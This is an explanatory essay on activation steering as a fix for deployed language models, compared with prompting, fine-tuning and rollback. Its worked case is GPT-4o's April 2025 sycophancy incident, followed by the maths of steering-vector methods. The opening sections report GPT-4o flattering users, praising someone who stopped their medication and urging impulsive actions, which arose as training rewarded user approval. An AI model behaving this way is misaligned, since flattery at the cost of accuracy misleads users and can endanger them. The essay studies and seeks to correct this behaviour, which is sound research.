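# Activation steering as a way to correct deployed language models, compared with prompting and fine-tuning

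## The problem: correcting a fault in a model already in use

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers the model computes internally while it runs. It changes neither the model's weights (the fixed numbers that training produces) nor the user's text. It grew out of interpretability research, where people altered a model's internals mainly to find out what those internals did. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering should now be counted among the ordinary ways of adapting a model, alongside prompting (changing the instructions the model receives) and fine-tuning (training it further).

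The appeal of activation steering is clearest when a model already in public use turns out to have a fault. A developer can change a prompt in minutes, but the model may not follow it consistently. Fine-tuning changes the model itself but takes longer. Steering might correct the fault more reliably than a prompt and with less effort than fine-tuning. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or candour, is a good test case, partly because OpenAI once had to correct it quickly and then wrote about what it did.

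### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company described the change in the model's manner as subtle and said the model would be more proactive and better at guiding conversations.

In *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken collected examples for the BBC of what users got instead. One Reddit user told ChatGPT about stopping their medication and reported the reply "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." Other users posted screenshots in which the chatbot praised them for getting angry at someone who asked for directions, or for saving a toaster from a runaway trolley at the cost of several animals. Willison (2025), a developer who follows language models closely, reproduced a reply in which the chatbot called a plan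 to sell excrement as a gag gift "genius". These are users' own reports, and OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case, but its own description of the model's behaviour was hardly milder. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of its two accounts, the company wrote that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

OpenAI watched the update over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT places ahead of every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow the same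 day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). People had the faulty model for three to five days.

OpenAI did not publish the wording of the prompt edit, but Willison compared leaked copies from before and after. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". According to a correction Willison added later, OpenAI confirmed that the old sentence did not cause the problem, although an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had earlier blamed the original system message. OpenAI also confirmed that the new prompt was a stopgap until the rollback was finished. It wrote that the edit was meant to mitigate much of the harm quickly but gave no measurement, so it is unclear how well the edit worked. Mikhail Parakhin,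 a former Microsoft executive, doubted at the time that prompting could fix the problem, since fine-tuning had put the sycophancy into the weights.

OpenAI also attributed the fault to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before deployment, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of the tests tracked sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the update.

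Few people dispute that this was a fault, since OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, likewise told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

### What counts as sycophancy

The word "sycophancy" covers several behaviours, and a correction might work on one and miss another. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, give the example of a user who writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. Calling the user brilliant is flattery, whatever answer follows. Accepting 5 is sycophantic agreement, but if the user had claimed 6, agreeing would have been genuine. Vennemeyer and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only where the model gives the right answer to a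 neutral version of the question, because otherwise ignorance would look like deference. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that praise and agreement can each occur without the other.

Opinions are harder, since there is often no correct answer to compare with. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three published tests that between them show how differently researchers measure the thing:

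- In a test of agreement with opinions, the user describes their background and beliefs and then asks the model to choose between two positions in politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's stated view.
- In a test of giving way under pushback, the model first answers a mathematical or medical question correctly. The user then objects in four escalating steps, starting with a simple rebuttal and ending with a citation. The score is the share of correct answers that the model abandons.
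- A test of social sycophancy uses requests for advice, among them Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A second model checks whether the reply validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts a premise it should have challenged.

A model's score on one kind of sycophancy is a poor guide to its score on another. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares how models respond when a user states a wrong opinion and when a user objects without adding any content, using only questions that the model demonstrably gets right otherwise. Bare objection changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer in 38.6% of cases, slightly more than a single stated opinion did (32.8%). It changed Mistral-7B-Instruct's answer in 10.7% of cases, the lowest rate of any condition tried on that model.

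Most of the complaints about GPT-4o concerned flattery and social sycophancy. An experiment that counts abandoned arithmetic answers therefore measures something fairly different from the problem in the reply about the medication. It is also less clear how much social sycophancy a developer should remove. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) notes broad agreement that a model should not bend its judgement to please the user, while the status of validation and praise depends on context. In the studies behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people viewed excitement positively but not obsequiousness, though both are facets of sycophancy. A correction that removed all warmth would probably go too far.

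### Inside the model

Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, which each layer of the model updates in turn. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

Each update is an addition. If h is the activation that enters a layer, the layer does this:

h′ = h + Attn(LN(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

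LN rescales the activations. Attn (attention) brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. The weights are the numbers inside these components. Each layer adds its result to the activations it receives, so the activations form a running total across the layers, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token, selects a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

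Steering makes use of the addition by replacing h with h + αv at a chosen layer. The steering vector v is a direction in activation space associated with some behaviour, usually found by comparing activations on examples with and without that behaviour. The coefficient α sets the strength and sign, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour. All later layers work from the altered total, and attention carries the change to later tokens.

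### Four corrections

Ostermann and colleagues compare a model's behaviour to a path across a landscape. Prompting changes where the path starts, steering deflects the path, and fine-tuning reshapes the landscape. A developer's only other option for dealing with a fault is to roll back to an earlier version of the model, which replaces the whole landscape with an older one.

| Correction | What changes | Who can do it | When it takes effect | How to undo it |
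|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text the model receives before the user's message | The developer, companies that build on the model, and users through custom instructions | At the next conversation or sooner | Delete or rewrite the text |
| Activation steering | Activations at one or more layers, while the model runs | Whoever runs the model and has access to its internals | At the next token, once a tested vector exists | Set the coefficient to zero |
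| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a small trained add-on in the cheap form called LoRA | Whoever holds the weights, or customers where the provider offers training | After data collection, training, testing and redeployment | Restore saved weights, or detach the add-on |
| Rollback | The whole model | Whoever serves the model and kept the earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | Redeploy the newer version |

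The column on access matters because access determines which corrections are available. A company that rents a closed model over the internet can write a prompt right away, but it can change the activations only if the provider allows it. Without that access, the company can't use steering, however well it works. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can use all four corrections.

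Full fine-tuning seems easier to reverse than Ostermann and colleagues suggest, provided the developer keeps copies of earlier models. They rate it as hard to reverse because going back means retraining from the base model, but OpenAI had a copy of the earlier GPT-4o and returned to it in a day. The main loss in a rollback is everything else in the update, which for GPT-4o included changes to memory and to problem-solving in science and mathematics.

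A rollback also requires an earlier version without the fault, and for sycophancy there may not be one. Yang and colleagues tested three open models (SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B) at successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after the next stage, training on preferences between answers. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. These results don't contradict OpenAI's explanation involving thumbs-up ratings, which concerns one late update to a much more heavily used model. But they do suggest that undoing an update removes only the sycophancy that the update added. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI claimed only that the restored version was more balanced, and it also promised changes to training and system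 prompts.

OpenAI routinely uses the methods at both ends of the table, changing the system prompt and rolling back the model. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deployment, when automated monitoring detected more content flags. In January 2026 it changed the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant with a new system prompt. In response to the sycophancy of April 2025, it went straight from changing the prompt to rolling back the model, and neither account of the incident mentions trying to change the activations.

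### Five tests for a middle layer

Ostermann and colleagues compare methods on eight criteria, including reliability, specificity, efficiency and reversibility. They based their ratings on earlier papers, ran no new experiments, and call the result "indicative rather than definitive". For the narrower task of repairing a deployed model, whether steering is a useful middle option between prompting and fine-tuning depends on five things that can be tested by experiment.

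The most obvious thing to measure is how much the correction reduces the fault. For sycophancy, this means measuring the drop in the kind people complained about and comparing it with what a carefully written prompt or a fine-tuned version of the same model achieves. Comparing steering with a weak prompt would make it look better than it is. The comparison also requires a measurement from before the correction, and OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its deployment process when GPT-4o went wrong.

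Specificity is the degree to which a correction changes the unwanted behaviour and nothing else. Tests of specificity should cover behaviour close to the fault. A model that has stopped accepting 5 as the answer to 18 − 12 should still accept 6, and it should still correct its own wrong answer when the user rightly objects. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on the pushback test but would be worse to use.

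A correction can also damage behaviour unrelated to the fault, such as mathematics, fluency or the refusal of dangerous requests. Ostermann and colleagues treat this as part of specificity, but it needs separate tests, because a model can pass every check on agreement and praise while its code gets worse. They give two reasons to expect side effects from steering: activations represent many concepts in overlapping form, so steering one may change others, and researchers do not yet understand well how steering interacts with safety behaviour learned in training.

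A correction is reliable if it still works when the wording, topic or length of the conversation changes, and if the same method works on the next model. A correction that works well on average can still fail many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a correction that failed for one in a thousand of them would have failed half a million people a week.

Steering should also be judged on the resources it takes, which include the examples and computation needed to build a vector, the time people spend choosing a layer and a coefficient, the testing, and any slowdown each time the model runs. It should take less work than fine-tuning, but prompting is a harder comparison because a prompt takes almost no effort to write, and OpenAI had a new one in place overnight. If steering does no better than a good prompt on the other four tests, taking less work than fine-tuning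 won't give anyone who can change the prompt a reason to use it.

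## How a steering correction is built

Suppose a developer wants a model to agree less readily with its users. The developer collects examples of the model agreeing and disagreeing, records the activations in each case, and subtracts one average from the other to get a steering vector. The developer then picks a layer and a coefficient using separate examples, adds the vector while the model writes, and measures what changes. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) applies this method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model.

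### From examples to a vector

Buchan wrote two contradictory statements on each of 25 topics, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats", or "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round". In each trial, a user states one of them as an opinion and asks whether the model agrees, yes or no. The contrasting examples are the replies in which the model agrees and those in which it disagrees.

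The groups should differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. If the model agreed mostly about pets and disagreed mostly about astronomy, the difference between the groups would partly reflect the subject. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the best-known method, avoids most of this problem with multiple-choice questions. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses each question twice, followed once by the letter of the sycophantic answer and once by the letter of the other answer, so the two texts differ by a single letter. That letter also affects the activations, so if the sycophantic answer were always (A), the vector would partly encode the letter. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations to check whether they separate by behaviour as well as by letter. In Llama 2, the separation by behaviour began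 about a third of the way through the layers.

The number of examples varies a lot. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026), which compares several vectors for reducing sycophancy, used about 2,000 pairs to build its CAA vector. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 144 examples for each of 500 concepts, because the benchmark was meant to test methods that need little data.

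The developer next runs the model on every example and saves its activation at a chosen layer and token. Buchan saved the last token before the reply, when the model has processed the user's statement but has not yet written anything. Panickssery and colleagues saved the token of the answer letter. This step involves no training, only ordinary runs of the model. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

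v = mean(disagree) − mean(agree)

For example, suppose an activation has only three numbers, and the average activation is (2, 1, 0) when the model agrees and (0, 1, 1) when it disagrees. Then v = (0 − 2, 1 − 1, 1 − 0) = (−2, 0, 1). The second number has the same average in both groups, so adding v does not change it.

The steered activation is then

h′ = h + αv

With α = 0.5, the activation h = (1.5, 0.8, 0.2) becomes (1.5 − 1, 0.8 + 0, 0.2 + 0.5) = (0.5, 0.8, 0.7). It started fairly close to the average for agreement and moved most of the way to the average for disagreement. The order of subtraction is a convention. Kelkar and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their CAA vector points towards sycophancy and they apply it with a negative coefficient.

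The subtraction keeps every consistent difference between the groups, including unwanted ones. Buchan's agreeing examples include both replies that accept true statements and replies that humour the user, so there is little reason to expect v to reduce only the second kind. Buchan designed the experiment to test this, and the steered model became less likely to affirm that the Earth is round.

### Choosing a layer and a coefficient

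Panickssery and colleagues tried steering at every layer of two Llama 2 models with coefficients of −1 and 1. The effect was largest around layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. Buchan compared three layers by how well their activations predicted agreement on topics kept out of the training data. Layer 8 did best, with an AUC of 0.81 against 0.77 at layer 16 and 0.72 at layer 24 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Steering at layer 24 had almost no effect, which suggests that earlier layers had largely determined whether the model would agree.

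The coefficient must be large enough to have an effect but small enough not to ruin the text. Buchan tried eight values from 0 to 4. Up to 2, more than 88% of the replies were still valid answers. At 4, fewer than 68% were, and Buchan treats this as the point where the output collapses. Panickssery and colleagues also limited the range of coefficients, after larger ones made the writing worse in evaluations by both GPT-4 and human readers.

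Coefficients from different papers are not comparable, because the size of the push is α multiplied by the length of v. In the example above, v has length √5, or about 2.24, so α = 0.5 moves the activation by 1.12. Buchan uses the difference between the averages without rescaling it, and sets α = 2 in the main test. Kelkar and colleagues rescale every vector to length 1, and their coefficients for the same task are around 2,000 for Gemma 2 27B and 200 for Qwen 3 32B. Qwen's coefficient is smaller because its activations at the steered layer are smaller. A developer therefore can't copy a coefficient from one model to another, or even from one paper's code to another's, without checking how each scales its vectors.

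If a developer tries several settings on the test questions and reports the best, the result will look better than it should. Kelkar and colleagues therefore split their 300 questions into halves for tuning and testing. On the tuning half, they chose the coefficient at which a vector's effect differed most, in the expected direction, from the average effect of ten random vectors at the same coefficient. They repeated this with five different splits and kept the coefficient chosen most often. Because the splits overlapped, 18 to 22 of the 150 questions in each final test had also been used for tuning in another split. The researchers report this and call the test "largely held out". Wu and colleagues used a simpler method. For each concept, they tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, chose the best strength on five of them and scored it on the other five.

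Panickssery and colleagues were less strict, since they compared layers on the same 50 questions per behaviour that they used for evaluation. This probably inflates their results a little. However, the best layers were similar for all seven behaviours they tested, so the choice of layer was unlikely to be due to chance.

### Applying the vector and measuring the result

During generation, a few lines of code add αv at the chosen layer as the model processes tokens. Kelkar and colleagues add it at every token, including those in the user's message. CAA adds it only at tokens after the user's message.

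A developer can also build a steering vector into the model's weights if the vector never changes. Many layers already include a bias, a constant that the layer adds to its result, and Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) showed in *Inference-Time Intervention* that the vector can be added to this bias. They released an edited version of Llama 2 with the correction built in. The edited model needs no extra code and runs at its normal speed, but turning the correction off requires changing the weights back. This method is somewhat like fine-tuning because it changes the weights, but it does so without further training of the model.

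The last step is to compare the steered model with the unsteered one on new questions. Buchan counted agreement with both opposing statements on each topic. A model that usually agrees with both "Cats are better than dogs" and its opposite is probably deferring to the user, while a model that agrees with only one may have a preference. Testing both sides also shows whether steering has reduced agreement with true statements.

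Kelkar and colleagues measured probabilities instead of counting answers. Their sycophancy score is

log p(sycophantic answer) − log p(honest answer)

and a positive score means that the model favours the sycophantic answer. The score can show small changes that a count would miss. For example, if steering lowers the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.8 to 0.6 and the honest answer takes up the rest, the score falls from 1.39 to 0.41. The model still prefers the sycophantic answer, so a user who sees only its top choice would notice no improvement. For this reason Kelkar and colleagues also report how often the preferred answer changes.

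Developers also compare each vector with random vectors of the same length, because any large enough disturbance may change a model's answers. If random vectors also reduce sycophancy, part of the improvement doesn't come from the direction the developer chose. Multiple-choice tests don't show how a steered model behaves in ordinary conversation, so Panickssery and colleagues also had the steered models write open-ended answers, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10 for the behaviour in question. These answers are closer to what people complained about in GPT-4o, but the ratings depend on another model's judgement.

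### Where the recipe came from

The main methods date from 2023, but the idea is older. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues trace it to image generation, where researchers could make a face smile by moving activations along a suitable direction. An early system for text, the Plug-and-Play Language Model, used a separate classifier to adjust a language model's activations while it wrote, which required repeated forward and backward passes through the model. In 2022, Subramani and others found steering vectors for particular sentences, but each vector needed its own search by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation also used in training.

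In June 2023, Li and colleagues published inference-time intervention, a method meant to make LLaMA models answer more truthfully. They had noticed that a simple classifier could often distinguish true answers from false ones using the model's activations, even when the model gave a false answer. The method shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer.

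Turner and colleagues, working independently of Li and colleagues, followed in August with activation addition, which needs only two short prompts and no training. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the resulting vector to the model's activations. The model had previously continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". They describe such vectors as "virtual bias terms".

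In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues set out a broader programme in *Representation Engineering*, covering both reading concepts from activations and controlling behaviour by changing those activations. To read a concept such as honesty, they show the model varied texts, ask it how much of the concept each contains, and fit a direction to the resulting activations. Wu and colleagues tested a version that takes the differences between random pairs of activations, scales each difference to length 1, and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences vary most.

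Panickssery and colleagues introduced CAA in December. Their method uses the same subtraction and addition steps as activation addition, but averages over hundreds of prompt pairs because a vector from a single pair also captures accidental features of the two prompts. They criticised the earlier method for failing on some behaviours, for depending on the wording of the prompt, and for having been tried only on GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019. The current version of Turner and colleagues' paper includes experiments on OPT and LLaMA-3, so the last criticism no longer holds. Later experiments on sycophancy tend to use CAA as the standard for comparison, partly because sycophancy was one of the seven behaviours in the CAA paper.

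### Other sources of directions

Vectors other than the mean difference between agreeing and disagreeing replies can also serve as v. Persona vectors also come from a difference between averages, but the developer starts with a description of a trait instead of a dataset. According to Kelkar and colleagues, an automated pipeline turns the description into contrasting responses, filters them, and then computes the vector. The developer doesn't have to write hundreds of questions about sycophancy, but the model that generates the responses determines much of how the trait is defined.

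Role vectors don't require any examples of sycophancy. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) listed 275 roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4. For each role, they wrote five system prompts asking the model to play it and combined them with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. Another model judged whether each response was fully, partly or not at all in the role. The researchers discarded the responses that failed, dropped roles with too few successful ones, and averaged the activations over all tokens in the rest. They also collected 1,200 responses from the model behaving normally.

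The same averages can produce different vectors. Kelkar and colleagues subtract the normal average from the average for a role, such as Skeptic or Judge, and use the result to push the model towards that role. Lu and colleagues subtract the average of all the roles from the normal average. They call the result the Assistant Axis, and it measures how closely a model is keeping to its usual behaviour. Reusing the averages saves work only in extracting the vector, because a role vector must still be tuned for the task. Kelkar and colleagues chose its coefficient using sycophancy questions.

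Probes offer another way to find a direction, and they also help to choose where to apply it. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked models factual questions and then replied to correct answers with mild doubt ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?"). They labelled each case by whether the model gave way, and trained a probe on the activations of every attention head to predict the label:

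p(gives way) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w·h multiplies the matching numbers of w and h and adds up the products, and the sigmoid turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b, and w is then the direction of sycophancy in that head. To steer, Genadi and colleagues use

h′ = h + α · s · w/‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and s is a standard deviation, which adjusts the push to how much the activations normally vary. A negative α reduces sycophancy. They steer only the heads whose probes did best on validation data. With a mean-difference vector, a developer has to try steering at each place to learn where it works, while a probe's accuracy suggests a place in advance.

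A probe's high accuracy only suggests where steering will work. In Gemma-3 4B, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 was 99.6% accurate, yet steering the residual stream worked less well than steering the heads. Li and colleagues found something similar for truthfulness. In the same heads, steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers worked better than steering along the probe's own direction w, so they used probes to select 48 heads and mean differences to steer them. A probe is trained to separate two groups, and what separates them best can be a small but consistent detail that has little influence on what the model writes.

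A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies many directions at once. It is a second network trained to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for adding it back, and steering uses the second as v. The developer doesn't have to write contrasting examples for each behaviour, but does have to find the right feature. Wu and colleagues used features from GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, with labels written by another model. They note that these labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy could look for a feature that is active on labelled sycophantic replies and inactive on honest ones, but this again requires contrasting examples.

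Finally, a developer can learn the vector by training. In the simplest version, which Wu and colleagues call a supervised steering vector, the model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts a single vector w so that the steered model becomes more likely to produce a set of example responses. In symbols, training minimises

−Σ log P(yₜ | y₍<t₎, x; h ← h + w)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the example response, y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it, and the sum runs over the whole response. Ordinary fine-tuning on example responses has the same objective, but changes the weights to achieve it.

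Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, trains one vector of length 1 to detect a concept and to produce it. For each token i, it first computes a detection score:

aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ·w)

It then averages the k highest scores in the text and adds w to every token in that proportion:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + (average of the k highest scores) · w

If four tokens score 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, and k is 2, the average is 2 and the method adds 2w to each of the four activations. Training minimises

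−Σ log P(yₜ | y₍<t₎, x) + λ · (sum of the scores outside the k highest)

with the probabilities taken from the steered model. The first part rewards the model for producing the example responses. The second part penalises detection scores on other tokens (here λ · 0.5), so that w picks out a few relevant tokens and stays near zero on the rest. After training, Wu and colleagues use w in the same way as a mean-difference vector, adding αw with a separately chosen strength. Of the steering methods in their benchmark it was the only one to come close to fine-tuning. It also needs gradients, which a mean difference doesn't, so some of the simplicity of steering is lost.

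### Deciding when to push

All the methods so far can add the same vector to every token of every conversation. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies a weakness in adding a constant vector, which is that the push stays the same however much of the behaviour is already present. In the three-number example, an activation that already equals the average for disagreement, (0, 1, 1), becomes (−1, 1, 1.5) after the same push of 0.5v. The model was going to disagree anyway, and steering moves its activation well past that average.

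A developer can instead apply the vector only when a condition holds. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), Lee, Padhi and colleagues use two vectors. The behaviour vector v makes the model refuse, and a condition vector c indicates what sort of request the user has made. The steered activation is

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · αv

where proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions match. The function f is 1 if the similarity passes a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, so it works as a switch. (In practice Lee and colleagues also apply a further transformation to the projection to make the switch more predictable.)

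They build the condition vector much as they build the behaviour vector, but from example requests instead of example replies. To detect harmful requests, they generated 4,050 examples across 45 categories and matched each with an ordinary instruction. They averaged the activations over every token of each request, subtracted the overall mean, and used PCA to find the direction along which the activations varied most. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two kinds of request, and for which side of the threshold should trigger the push, because harmful requests score higher than harmless ones at some layers and lower at others. In one model, Hermes 2 Pro, the code checks the similarity at layer 7 and begins the push when it is below 0.048. Once the condition is met, the code adds the behaviour vector for the rest of the reply.

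The right condition for sycophancy is less clear. Hate speech or a request for legal advice is visible in the prompt. A condition vector could probably detect that a user has stated an opinion, but whether the model should agree depends on whether the user is right. Buchan found that activations for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with facts occupy largely separate regions at layer 8. A condition might therefore be able to tell them apart, but the experiment did not include one.

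Activation capping makes the size of the push depend on the activation itself. Lu and colleagues use it to keep a model from drifting too far from its usual character. With v rescaled to length 1, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on v, or how far the activation extends in that direction, and τ is the lowest projection the developer will allow. Suppose τ = 1. If the projection is 0.4, then min(0.4 − 1, 0) = −0.6, and the rule adds 0.6v, which raises the projection to exactly 1. If the projection is 1.7, then min(1.7 − 1, 0) = 0, and the rule leaves the activation unchanged. Adding 0.6v to every activation would also raise 0.4 to 1, but it would needlessly raise 1.7 to 2.3. To set an upper limit instead, the developer replaces min with max.

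Lu and colleagues chose the capping threshold τ from data. They projected 912,000 responses onto the Assistant Axis, including responses in which the model was playing other roles, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections as the lower limit. The 25th best balanced reducing harmful responses with preserving ability, and it was close to the average for the model's normal replies. Capping a single layer was not enough, perhaps because later layers can restore what the cap removes. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Lu and colleagues chose these settings using the same jailbreak prompts and ability tests on which they report results, although they also tried them on separate conversations.

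## What theory says about steering, prompts and weight changes

### A fixed steering vector is a bias

Many of the calculations inside a transformer layer have the same form: a matrix of weights W multiplies a list of numbers h, and the layer adds its bias b. If a developer adds the steering vector αv to the result at every token, then

Wh + b + αv = Wh + (b + αv)

Adding a steering vector αv to the output of a linear layer with bias b is the same as changing the bias to b + αv. The last step of an MLP is a linear layer, and its output goes straight into the residual stream. Adding αv to the residual stream after the MLP therefore has the same effect as adding it to that bias. Li and colleagues used this equivalence to build their correction into Llama 2. If a model has no bias at that point, the developer can add one.

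Steering and editing weights therefore differ partly in where the correction is stored. Separate steering code lets whoever runs the model set the steering strength α to 2 in one conversation and 0 in the next. Adding αv to a bias gives everyone who uses that copy of the model the same correction, although subtracting αv removes it.

Steering is equivalent to changing a bias only if the same vector is added at every token. CAA adds its vector only after the user's message, which a constant bias can't do. The correction in activation capping can be written as v · max(0, τ − ⟨h, v⟩), which is what a single extra neuron would add if it output zero whenever the projection of h onto v was above τ. A developer could also build that neuron into a model, but this would require more than changing a bias.

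A prompt leaves W and b unchanged. It adds tokens ahead of the user's message, and attention carries information from them into h. Its effect can therefore vary with what the user writes, while a fixed vector adds the same shift every time. A vector can still reproduce some of what a prompt does. Ostermann and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Liu and others computed a shift in activations from a few worked examples. Applying the shift worked about as well as putting the examples in the prompt, or better.

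### Preference and utility

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, extend the bias argument to fine-tuning and LoRA. They write all three as changes to the same layer:

h_next = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Fine-tuning the layer changes both W and b. LoRA usually changes only W, adding a ΔW that is the product of two much smaller matrices. Steering changes only b. The multipliers m₁ and m₂ set the strength of these changes, so a developer can apply half of a fine-tuning update as easily as half of a steering vector.

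The methods differ greatly in size. For a layer that turns 3,584 numbers into 1,024, fine-tuning can adjust about 3.7 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 8 has 36,864, and a steering vector has 1,024. They also differ in what they can do, because the change in the layer's output is

Δh = m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb

The first term depends on h, so a weight change can push harder in some contexts than in others. In principle, it could reduce agreement mainly when the user is wrong. A fixed vector gives the same push whether the user is right or wrong, although later layers may respond to it differently.

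*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Fierro and Roger, 2025) extends the subtraction used for steering vectors to weights. Fierro and Roger fine-tune one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtract one set of weight changes from the other. Adding the difference to a model's weights strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour. They used this method to reduce sycophancy, among other things, and report that it often generalises further than activation steering. The dependence on h may be part of the reason.

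To compare methods, Xu and colleagues separate two effects of a correction. Preference is the model's leaning towards one side of a concept, such as writing a favourable restaurant review instead of an unfavourable one. Utility is its ability to write a coherent, relevant review at all. For each request they take a matched pair of answers, A₊ and A₋, and assume that the probability of each is the product of a shared utility and a preference:

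P(A₊) = P(utility) · P(preference for +)

P(A₋) = P(utility) · P(preference for −)

Dividing one line by the other cancels the utility, while adding them cancels the preferences, which sum to 1. This gives two scores:

preference log-odds = log [P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

utility log-odds = log [(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))]

Suppose the favourable review has probability 0.03 and the unfavourable one 0.01 (real probabilities for whole texts are far smaller). The preference score is log 3, or 1.10, and the utility score is log(0.04/0.96), or −3.18. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.018 and 0.002, preference rises to 2.20 and utility falls to −3.89. The favourable review is now nine times as likely as the unfavourable one, up from three times, but the total probability of the two reviews has halved.

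Kelkar and colleagues measure sycophancy with a preference log-odds. If steering halved the probability of both the sycophantic and the honest answer, this score would stay the same, so it needs a separate check on the quality of the text.

The separation works less well for sycophancy than for restaurant reviews. A favourable review and an unfavourable one can be equally competent, but if a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, only one of the two answers is correct. The utility score also counts only the two chosen answers, so a model that switched to a third, equally good one would appear to have got worse.

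### The cost of pushing harder

Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility scores in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct while varying the multiplier m. Their tests covered psychopathic tendencies, power-seeking and ten concepts from AXBENCH. Steering, LoRA and direct weight changes produced curves of similar shape. Preference changed in roughly a straight line at small m, then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell as m moved away from 0 in either direction.

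Their explanation is that activations from ordinary text occupy a limited region of activation space, which they call a manifold, and that later layers work reliably only near it. A validity factor D(m), between 0 and 1, describes how well the later layers can still use the altered activation:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is where the push comes closest to the region, and L and p set how quickly validity falls with distance from there. Pushes in the two directions have separate values of all three. The scores then follow

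preference log-odds = (cm + k) · D(m) + constant

utility log-odds = k′ · D(m) + constant

where c measures how well the push lines up with the preference, and k and k′ describe the model before steering. The first formula contains both a gain, cm, and a loss, D(m). The second contains only the loss, because Xu and colleagues assume that a push along the preference direction has almost no direct effect on utility.

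For example, let m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, c = 1 and k = 0. At m = 1, 2 and 4, D is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so the preference term m · D(m) is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Doubling the strength from 2 to 4 therefore weakens the intended effect and also damages the text.

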